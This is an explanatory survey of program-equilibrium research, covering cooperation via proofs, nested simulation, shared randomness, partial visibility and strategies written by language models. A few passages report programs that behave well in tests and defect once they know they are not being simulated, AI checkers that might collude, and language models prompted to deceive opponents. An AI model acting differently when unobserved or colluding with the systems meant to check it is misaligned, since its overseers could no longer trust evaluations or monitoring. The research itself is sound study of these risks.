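Filan's more direct test, whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, is hard to adapt to simulation. The opponent responds to the program's text, so the program would have to run the opponent on the text of a different program that defects. There are many such programs, and the opponent may respond differently to DefectBot than to a more complicated program that also defects. The test is clearer in games where programs can run each other but not read each other, because a program could run the opponent and answer D every time the simulated opponent tried to run it.

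### Cooperation between different designs

Two communities might independently choose different ways to make cooperation robust, one using proofs and the other simulation. Their programs would then differ in both source code and method, but Oesterheld proves that they can still cooperate. If ε is positive and at most 2/3, and PrudentBot's threshold meets a condition given below, any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, a modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these programs.

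For simplicity, Oesterheld ignores DUPOC's length limit, which makes it the same as FairBot. Let P be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC. The proof has four steps:

1. If P is provable, DUPOC cooperates, because that is the condition it checks.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, P is true, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies DUPOC.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this from the texts of the two programs.
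4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

DUPOC therefore finds its proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies its move. The argument resembles the one for two FairBots, except that only one program searches for a proof. Oesterheld explains that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

The argument requires proving statements in Peano Arithmetic about a program that flips coins. Oesterheld therefore treats the coin flips as an infinite string of random bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for instance, the program cooperates at once when the first three bits are all 0. The proof then has only two cases, strings that begin with three 0s and strings that don't.

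The case of CIMCIC is easier and doesn't require Löb's theorem. CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent does too. Step 2 of the argument above shows that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, so CIMCIC finds the proof and cooperates.

PrudentBot needs a modification because of the coin. The original cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε, so the two programs cooperate if

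θ ≤ 1 − ε.

With θ = 0.95, PrudentBot cooperates with an ε-grounded FairBot whose ε is 0.05 or less. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.3, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9. Both would get 3 if the threshold were slightly lower or ε slightly smaller. So the two communities don't need to agree on a program text or a method, but a PrudentBot's author needs to set θ low enough for the largest ε that others are likely to use.

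Each pair that cooperates is also an equilibrium, because no player can get more than 3 against any of the four programs. A player who expects to meet one of the four, but doesn't know which, can therefore submit any of them if θ and ε satisfy the condition.

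## Simulation with three or more players

In a three-player game, an ε-grounded FairBot would need to simulate both opponents, and the runs could then multiply without end.

Let f(t) be the probability that a computation goes at most t levels deep. The program stops at once with probability ε. Otherwise it starts two simulations, and both must finish within t − 1 levels, so

f(0) = ε and f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)².

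Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below 1/2, f(t) never rises above ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and so on, approaching 1/9, so the program fails to produce any action eight times out of nine. It halts with probability 1 only if ε is at least 1/2, but then it cooperates at least half the time without checking anyone. In general, halting with probability 1 requires that each run start at most one other run on average, so with ten players ε would have to be at least 8/9.

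### Who defected first?

In some games, each program needs to simulate only one opponent. Take a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including themselves, while a defector takes 2 for themselves instead. A program can cooperate without simulating anyone with probability ε, and otherwise simulate one opponent at random and copy it. If player 1 defects with probability q and ε is 0.1, each of the others defects with probability of about 0.82q. On average, player 1 gains q by defecting but loses about 1.64q because the others defect. These programs form an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

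This works because defection punishes everybody, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give another game in which players do need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from one of them to the other. If both cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, they get 11. Player 3 can reduce this to 8 by defecting in return, and player 1 can reduce it to 5 by also transferring 3 from player 2 to player 3. Defecting is unprofitable only if both of them punish player 2.

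Suppose player 1's program simulates one of the other players at random and punishes that player if they defect. When player 2 defects and player 3 retaliates, the program finds a defector whichever one it simulates. Half the time it punishes player 3, which transfers a payoff of 3 to player 2. The transfers cancel on average, so player 2 gets 8, which is still more than 6. Cooper and colleagues show that changing the probabilities or the punishment rule does not help, as long as each program runs at most one simulation on average.

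### Trimming the random numbers

Their remedy is to make all the simulations stop together. As in Oesterheld's compatibility proofs, a program's coin flips are an input, here an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the program can choose which list it receives. In the version with shared randomness, all the players' programs receive the same list. Cooper and colleagues call the resulting program a correlated πBot, where π is again a strategy for a repeated game:

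```
correlated πBot(other programs' texts, shared list):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        run every player's program, including my own,
            on the list without its first T + 1 − t numbers
        record the actions as the moves of round t
    play π's response to the recorded moves
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T = 3 and the program is in round 4 of an imagined repeated game. It needs the moves of the three earlier rounds:

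1. For round 1, it removes three numbers and runs everyone on a list that begins with 0.04. Each πBot finds that T = 0 and plays its opening move.
2. For round 2, it removes two numbers. The list now begins 0.81, 0.04, so each πBot is in round 2 and first works out round 1 for itself.
3. For round 3, it removes one number, leaving 0.35, 0.81, 0.04.

Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it, so the nesting can't go deeper than T levels. A program can't detect whether it is in a simulation, because a trimmed list looks like any other random list.

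The πBot has the full history of all players' moves, including its own, so it can play grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch, which the two-player version could not. It can also tell who defected first.

The programs still halt if the players choose different values of ε, because every chain ends by the first number below the smallest ε. They also halt against many programs of other designs, even if one opponent simulates the πBots several times on the untrimmed list, provided that opponent doesn't simulate itself and meets some technical conditions.

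### Storing results

The programs halt with probability 1, but they can take a very long time. With three players, a πBot in round T + 1 sets off 4^T runs, counting its own, which is about a trillion when T = 20. With ε = 0.1, T is at least 20 in 12% of games, and the average number of runs is infinite.

Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. With three programs and T earlier rounds, there are only 3T different simulations, or 60 when T = 20. If the computer stores each result and reuses it, the average running time becomes finite. Cooper and colleagues prove that this time grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided π is quick to compute.

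### A folk theorem with shared randomness

If the players could get certain payoffs in expectation by correlating their actions, and these payoffs give each player strictly more than their threat point, then for some ε there are correlated πBots that form a program equilibrium with exactly these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any number of players. Like Tennenholtz's folk theorem, their result covers nearly every individually rational outcome, but their programs don't compare texts.

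The proof translates the program game into a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. All the submitted programs read the same list, so they agree on the round and on what happened before it. The program game uses only the actions from the last round, which is round t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). In the repeated game, players receive a payoff in every round that is reached, and round t is reached with probability (1 − ε)^(t − 1). A player's expected payoff in the program game is therefore ε times their expected total in the repeated game.

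The translation also covers a player who deviates to another program, as long as all the programs still halt. The new program's behavior on lists that put it in round t counts as the player's strategy for round t. If the player can't gain by changing strategy in the repeated game, they can't gain by changing programs in the program game. The program game therefore also has the familiar equilibria of repeated games, in which players follow an agreed sequence of actions and punish the first player to depart from it.

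Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect by running off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The table gives pirate 1's payoffs:

| The other two pirates | Pirate 1 cooperates | Pirate 1 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 10 | 14 |
| One cooperates, one hires a lawyer | 10 | 14 |
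| Both hire lawyers | 9 | 9 |
| At least one defects | 0 | 14 |

A single lawyer can't stop a defector, but two lawyers limit everyone's payoff to 9. Suppose each πBot cooperates until someone fails to, and from then on hires a lawyer. A pirate whose program first defects in some round gains 4 if that round is the last and loses 1 if the game goes on. The round is the last with probability ε, so defecting doesn't raise the pirate's expected payoff if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, that is, if ε ≤ 1/5.

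### Why private coin flips must show

Programs may also have private lists of random numbers, and these could undermine the punishment. Suppose pirate 1's program defects whenever a private number is low. The other two programs do not have that number, so each must simulate pirate 1 using its own numbers. Pirate 1 might defect in one simulation and cooperate in the other. Then only one of the two programs would hire a lawyer, which achieves nothing.

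The πBots therefore run other programs with a special command that returns a warning mark instead of an action if the program has read its private list. The strategy π can then punish the mark like any other deviation. The command checks only whether the program reads the private numbers, because no procedure can decide in general whether a program's action depends on them.

In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes a thief who picks one of 20 things to steal and can be stopped only by guarding the right one. A private random choice would make the thief unpredictable. Filan objects that players might not expect punishment for using their own randomness. Oesterheld agrees that the rule could be looser in games where private randomness does little harm. For instance, a player might want private randomness to choose a password. If the program had to use the shared list, everyone could predict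 the password, and only the threat of punishment would stop them from using it.

### What the players must agree on

Unlike the two-player ε-grounded FairBot, correlated πBots need a common source of randomness, and they match a repeated game exactly only if all players also use the same ε. Oesterheld describes this as a tradeoff for the stronger result. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their behavior is harder to predict.

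Players without a public source of randomness could create one with a joint lottery like that of Kalai and colleagues. Each player includes a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine the strings to generate the shared list. But a finite string can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a latest possible round. A program that could recognise that round would know it was not in a simulation and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect longer strings to make this weakness harder and less profitable to exploit, but leave the details to future work.

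### Without shared randomness

An uncorrelated πBot follows the same steps but uses its own list, which it also passes to the programs it simulates. Each submitted program then works through a different imagined game, with its own length and history.

This still improves on the two-player programs that remember a single move. In the trust game where a greedy player 2 returns $2 and a charitable one returns $4, those programs could not sustain player 1 always sending the money and player 2 being charitable half the time. Uncorrelated πBots can nearly sustain this if player 2's program is charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones, and player 1's program keeps the money when player 2's last move was greedy and came in an odd round. With a small ε, this is an equilibrium in which both players get close to $3.

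With three pirates, universal cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Pirate 1 can submit a program that looks at the number just after the first one below ε, defects if it is less than q = 3/4, and otherwise cooperates. Trimming never removes that number, so within any one imagined game, pirate 1 defects in every round or in none. Looking at more rounds therefore reveals nothing more.

Pirate 1 really defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others finds a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of pirate 1's real action and of each other. When they find none, they must cooperate, because the history looks exactly as it does in equilibrium. Even if they always detect and punish with the full probability of 3/4, pirate 1 comes out ahead:

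- If they punish by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 three quarters of the time and 10 the rest, an average of 13. The total is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75.
- If they punish by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever they themselves defect. When pirate 1 cooperates, they get 10 if neither of the others punishes, which has probability 1/16, and 0 otherwise. The total is 14 × 3/4 + 10 × 1/4 × 1/16 = 10 21/32.

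Mixing the two punishments does no better, so pirate 1 always gets more than the 10 from cooperating. With shared randomness, the same program would fail because both lawyers would appear in exactly the games where pirate 1 defects, except those that end in round 1. With ε = 0.1, pirate 1 would average 9.5 when defecting.

Cooper and colleagues almost fully describe what uncorrelated πBots can sustain. Suppose a player deviates to some action with probability q, and each of the others independently punishes with probability q. For each action, the others need a punishment that makes every such deviation unprofitable. This condition is necessary, and a slightly stricter version is sufficient.

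### When correlation does not matter

The pirates have difficulty because two punishments must coincide. Correlation makes no difference if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games, uncorrelated πBots can reach any payoffs that the players could get by randomising independently, provided each player gets strictly more than their threat point.

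The game in which player 1 moves money between the other two players is an example. Player 1's program can punish whoever defected first, while the other two programs defect once anyone has defected. A player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is below 1/6.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, uncorrelated πBots can sustain the unequal outcome in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3. Programs that remember only one move cannot sustain this outcome.

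### The limits of simulation

Perhaps a cleverer program could do better without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, which they call simulationist programs. A simulationist program may run an opponent against the submitted programs or against other simulationist programs. It may not run an opponent against a program that compares the text of programs, because the result could reveal how the opponent's code is written.

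Some of these programs outperform uncorrelated πBots. Consider a harsher trust game, in which a greedy player 2 keeps all $6 and a fair one returns $4 and keeps $2. If player 2 is greedy with probability 0.1, it averages $2.40 when player 1 sends the money. If player 1's program checks with a single simulation, player 2 averages 0.9 × $2.40 = $2.16 overall, which beats the $2 from always being fair. If the program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both are fair, player 2 averages 0.81 × $2.40 = $1.94, and its best reply is to always be fair. Player 1 can run two independent simulations here because player 2's program outputs "fair" without simulating anyone.

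But without shared randomness, no simulationist programs can sustain universal cooperation among the pirates. The theorem behind this doesn't cover programs that would run forever if their simulations gave an unwanted result. It treats the depth of a program's nested simulations as its round, whatever the program's design. A player can deviate only when their own program's depth is at least some number t. The other programs can detect this only when their own depth is at least t + 1, because they must simulate the deviating program at depth t or more.

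For the pirates, let t be the largest number for which pirate 1's depth is at least t with probability 3/4 or more. Suppose pirate 1 defects at every depth of t or more.

1. Punishing by defection fails, because pirate 1 already averages at least 14 × 3/4 = 10.5.
2. Let p be the probability that pirate 1 defects and d the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, lawyers deter pirate 1 only if 4p(1 − d) ≤ d. Since p is at least 3/4, d must be at least 3/4 too. Pirate 2's depth must therefore be at least t + 1 with probability 3/4 or more.
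3. The same argument applies if pirate 2 defects at depths of at least t + 1. Pirate 1's depth must then be at least t + 2 with probability 3/4 or more.

This contradicts the choice of t as the largest such number. Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows the pirates to cooperate, so simulation without shared randomness cannot reach every outcome that the theorem allows.

Nobody knows exactly which outcomes it can reach. The theorem gives a necessary condition, and Cooper and colleagues sketch programs that might come close to meeting it by taking many samples of the earlier rounds and one of each later round, but they do not prove that these programs work. In two-player games, the condition allows every strictly individually rational outcome that meets a somewhat stronger form of Pareto-optimality, but whether suitable programs always exist is an open question. Oesterheld expects that proof-based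 programs with shared randomness could achieve a full folk theorem, though nobody has published a proof.

### Simulating the players jointly

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use a device that runs simulations for all the players to watch together. Before the players act, the device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. The simulated players first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of not running a simulation, in which case the players must act immediately. Only the real players' actions affect the payoffs.

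A single simulation with no others nested inside it would not help, because players who had watched it would know they were real and would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With nested simulations, a player who has watched any number of them could still be inside another. If the device refuses 1% of the time, the chance of being the real player is always 1%.

The deepest simulation corresponds to round 1 of a repeated game and the real interaction to the last round. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games give the same expected payoffs for any number of players, and a folk theorem follows. Cooper and colleagues describe correlated πBots as roughly a decentralised version of this device.

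As in other folk theorems, the equilibria include bad ones. For example, one player could demand that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if they all gain, since each must agree to let it simulate them.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations can also destroy cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who have watched the maximum number of simulations know they are real and defect. Players who have watched one fewer then have no reason to cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to zero.

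The device is easiest to build when the players need little contact with the outside world. Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who would each donate more to a charity if the other did. They send programs to a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs the nested simulations and donates whatever the top-level programs choose, up to $100,000 for each. The programs receive only the earlier donations as input, so they cannot tell a simulation from the real run. If they had to pay through their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems for the simulations.

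### Disclosing private information

All these results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends simulation to players with private information. In its example, two countries may go to war over territory, and only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Country 2 could avoid a war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore refuses, and war can follow even though both countries would prefer a settlement. A program acting for country 2 could instead disclose the information only if country 1's program will keep to the settlement.

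DiGiovanni and Clifton first prove a folk theorem for abstract devices that recognise one another exactly. The theorem covers all feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure, given their own information, if the others punished them without disclosing any of their information. The players need no separate incentive to report truthfully, because their disclosures are verifiable.

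The programs approximate these equilibria by simulation. Each discloses its player's information and plays its part of the agreed outcome if it finds that the others do the same. Otherwise it punishes. The programs stop simulating together because a shared signal gives all programs at the same simulation depth the same random numbers, without revealing the depth. No player can gain more than u((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1) by switching programs, where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01, this is about 2% of u.

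The programs can also read each other's mixed strategies directly, as Cooper and colleagues note, whereas πBots observe only single actions. Direct access to the strategies makes punishment simpler, and the programs need to look only one level down.

DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a program's source code may contain the information its player wants to disclose only conditionally, so sharing the code would give that information away. They suggest keeping the private information in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

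## Programs that are learned or only partly visible

Players rarely see each other's programs in full. They may only get to test the opponent's program on a few inputs, or know only which company wrote it. Their own programs may also come from training or a language model rather than from someone who knows the theory.

### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues model partial visibility by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The players choose from a finite library of programs that both know. A transparency map assigns each program in the library a probability distribution over the whole library. If player 2 submits program Q, player 1's program receives the distribution assigned to Q, which might give 70% to Q and 30% to a similar program. The map is part of the rules, so a player can change the belief the opponent's program receives only by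 submitting a different program.

If the map always gives probability 1 to the submitted program, the game is the ordinary program game. If the map gives the same distribution for every program, the programs get no information about each other, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

Existing programs need a new rule for acting on uncertain beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold α, which they call caution. Applied to DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that the opponent cooperates, the rule gives:

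```
cautious DUPOC(k, α)(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program Q with positive probability:
        if a proof of at most k symbols shows that Q cooperates
           when Q is certain of facing cautious DUPOC(k, α):
            total = total + the probability of Q
    if total ≥ α:
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

Unlike the original, this program is exploitable. Suppose α is 0.8 and DefectBot's entry in the map gives 85% to provable cooperators and 15% to DefectBot. Cautious DUPOC then cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0.

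### Deviations that the opponent cannot detect

Partial information is useless if a player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, the library contains another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on receiving that belief.

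They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and each submits one definite program, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly the base game's equilibria in which nobody randomises.

If the programs played a₁ and a₂ in equilibrium but a₁ were not a best reply to a₂, player 1 could switch to a program that looks the same to player 2 but plays a best reply. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before and still play a₂, so player 1 would gain. This contradicts the equilibrium assumption, and the same argument applies to player 2.

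In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in equilibrium if even one of them can deviate undetectably. If player 1 can, player 1 must defect in equilibrium. Player 2 would then get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so player 2 defects too.

If player 2 sees only how player 1's program behaves on a list of test inputs, player 1 can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real match. Tests deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the match from a test. The programs that simulate their opponents rely on the same condition.

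At full visibility no two programs look alike, so neither player can deviate undetected. The theorem establishes little about the cases in between. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a more informative map always sustains at least as much cooperation, because such a map also changes the inputs that programs receive and therefore what they do.

### Which programs spread

To study which equilibria players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues built a library of eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. The others simulate the opponent against simple programs:

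- TitForTatBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent.

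When programs are fully visible and players can randomise over them, the equilibria fall into three groups. The table uses the standard payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs that are all one lower, which doesn't change the equilibria.

| Probability of mutual cooperation | Programs that each player uses | Payoff to each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 3 |
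| 11/18 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 2.5 |
| 0 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 1 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. Without DUPOC, a player could gain by defecting. For example, if one player submits CooperateBot with probability x and DUPOC otherwise, an opponent who submits DefectBot has an expected payoff of 4x + (1 − x), which exceeds the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation when x is more than 2/3.

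Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it earns more than average. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in all of them, and in 955 it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but DUPOC can invade a population of DefectBots. DUPOC and DefectBot each earn 1 when they play against DefectBot, but when they play against DUPOC, DUPOC earns 3 and DefectBot earns 1. DUPOC's share therefore grows, though very slowly while it is rare.

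The result is fairly robust. Two of the 36 matches depend on proof searches by DUPOC whose outcomes are undecided. The main analysis assumes these searches fail. If they succeed instead, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. When two hostile programs were added, one of which defects only against DUPOC, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Most of the remaining populations were still at full defection when the simulations ended.

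All of these populations contained DUPOC from the start, so the simulations show that it spreads once someone has written it, but not whether players would come up with such a program themselves.

### How much visibility cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues modeled partial visibility with maps based on the distance between programs. The closer a program is to the one submitted, the more probability it receives. One family of maps measures distance by the number of opponents in the library that two programs treat differently, and the other by the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the programs' size.

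They measure visibility by the share t of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the map removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so at t = 0.5 an average of 1.5 bits remain. They tested levels of t in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Maps based on behaviour | Maps based on code |
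| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change to full cooperation is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and maps based on behaviour, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but every simulated population reaches full cooperation at t = 0.48 and at every higher level of visibility. The same pattern holds for the other levels of caution in the table. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and mutual cooperation averages about 20%.

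Programs with α = 1 need full visibility because at any lower level, every belief gives some probability to each of the eight programs. So a program that would defect against even one of them always defects.

These thresholds depend on several choices. Under the opposite assumption about DUPOC's undecided searches, there is no single threshold, and at high caution some cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low visibility. The thresholds are also for programs that add up probabilities. At every visibility level above 0, the most probable program in the belief is the one the opponent submitted, so a program that looked only for the highest probability would always identify its opponent. Better programs might therefore cooperate with much less visibility.

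The small library could make cooperation look easier than it is, because it contains no program that nearly copies DUPOC but defects. Players therefore cannot try the kind of disguised deviation the theorem is about. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned that AI systems meant to check one another might collude, in which case limiting what the systems know about each other could help.

### Seeing only how similar the programs are

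Programs can cooperate with far less information than a distribution over a library provides. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier model in which each program sees a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might know that their programs come from the same code base.

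Suppose each player submits a threshold θ, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is at most θ. That number is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus noise drawn separately for each program, uniformly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

If player 1 lowers their threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2, the thresholds differ by x. Player 1's program cooperates if x plus its noise is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x. Player 2's program still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates with probability 1 − x. Player 1 gains 2x by defecting more often but loses 3x because player 2 also defects more often, so player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 3 − x. Larger deviations do even worse, so the two thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium.

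Any other equal thresholds between 0 and 1 also form an equilibrium. With thresholds of 1/2, for example, each program cooperates half the time and each player gets 2. Thresholds of 0 or below give mutual defection.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for every individually rational outcome, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium, even if the measure can take only the values 0 and 1. Their proof tailors the measure to the outcome by setting it to 0 only when both players submit the intended programs, so it works much like the text comparison in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

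More natural measures allow fewer equilibrium outcomes. Suppose that the measure treats the players symmetrically, that nothing looks more similar to a program than its own copy, and that large values reveal little about the opponent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other symmetric games with additively separable payoffs, both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. Otherwise, the player who got less could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's program. Partial visibility can therefore help with the problem of too many equilibria, because full visibility also supports very unequal outcomes.

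### Why training starts with defection

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. They used a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player cooperates to the extent that their network's output matches a complicated target function. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The two networks took turns training to do as well as possible against each other.

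Training that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating with similar opponents raises a network's payoff only if the opponent already does the same. The best reply to a random network is to defect, so neither network gains by starting to cooperate.

The networks did better after a form of pretraining in which each learned to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. By the end of pretraining, they cooperated almost fully. They lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other, but in 26 of 28 runs they settled into partly cooperative equilibria. The average over all 28 runs was −2.77. The experiment shows that learning can preserve some cooperation, but the cooperation came from the pretraining, whose designers already knew what a cooperative equilibrium looks like.

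The difficulty remains even when programs are fully visible. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Hutter on programs with the same structure as the ε-grounded FairBot, which usually simulates and copies its opponent. The programs had a few parameters to learn. They learned to cooperate when each learner took account of how its own choices affected the other's learning, but not when each learned to best respond.

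### How strongly the opponent must respond

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, analyse when selfish training leads to cooperation. Each player chooses a number θ between −5 and 5. Player 1 cooperates with probability

p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and player 2 cooperates with probability p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, there is no response. During training, each player repeatedly moves their own number in the direction that raises their own payoff.

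In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's expected payoff is 1 − p₁ + 3p₂. Suppose both numbers start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time. The slope of σ there is 1/4, so if player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount h, p₁ rises by about h/4 and p₂ by about γh/4. Player 1's payoff changes by

−h/4 + 3γh/4 = (3γ − 1)h/4.

This is positive when γ is greater than 1/3. Above this threshold, training initially moves both players towards cooperation, and below it, training initially moves them towards defection. The ε-grounded FairBot has the same condition, with the copying probability 1 − ε in place of γ, so ε must be below 2/3.

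Todorov and colleagues use a payoff of 5 instead of 4 for a lone defector, which raises the threshold to 3/7. They trained players at 100 values of γ, with 20 random starts for each, and cooperation replaced defection close to the predicted threshold.

Training can also end at a point that is not an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7, both numbers rise to the maximum of 5, where both players almost always cooperate. p₂ has nearly levelled off there, so player 1 can lower θ₁ a long way before player 2 responds much. With the standard payoffs, player 1 could lower θ₁ to −4.25, cooperate only 32% of the time and still face an opponent who cooperates 88% of the time, which would raise player 1's payoff from 3 to 3.33. Training doesn't find this option because it takes only small steps, and small steps away from 5 do not help. With γ = 1.5, the point where both numbers are 5 is an equilibrium.

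In this model, someone has to set γ in advance. Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how to respond, using a small neural network whose initial response to the opponent plays the role of γ. Training led to high payoffs for both players when this response started at 1.5. It did not reliably find cooperation when the network started with no response to either number, even though the network could represent the cooperative rule.

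### Programs written by language models

Trained networks are hard for other programs to read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a network that takes another's weights as input may need millions of inputs, and that each network would have to grow to read the other. Networks that behave identically can also have very different weights, since reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the behaviour. Language models avoid much of this difficulty because they can read and write strategies as ordinary code.

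Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict a program's behavior. They gave the models 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with comments removed and revealing class names replaced, and 84% when nearly every name was a meaningless string. Several other models scored above 85% on the original code when they reasoned step by step. Programs that involve chance were harder to predict.

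This task is much easier than DUPOC's because an opponent that always cooperates does not react to the strategy's code, so there is no circularity. The models also make mistakes, whereas a sound proof that the opponent cooperates is never wrong.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both players. The programs played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins of the opponent's colour at the opponent's expense. Each program could read the opponent's current code during play. After each match, the model received the opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten series of ten matches for each pairing of three kinds of player. They prompted one kind only to maximise its score, another to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third to mislead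 the opponent when that helped.

GPT-4o classified the programs and found that the deceptive players attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to use feints often. But they did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three kinds of player did best against cooperative players, who lost a few points to the other two kinds.

When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate populations, the score-maximising players took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative players was stable, and so was one of only deceptive players.

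The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many became variants of tit for tat, which does not require reading code. Each match has ten rounds, so players can reward and punish each other as in any repeated game. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether reading code helps. A one-shot game, or a comparison in which the programs cannot read each other, would separate the effect of reading code from the effect of repetition.

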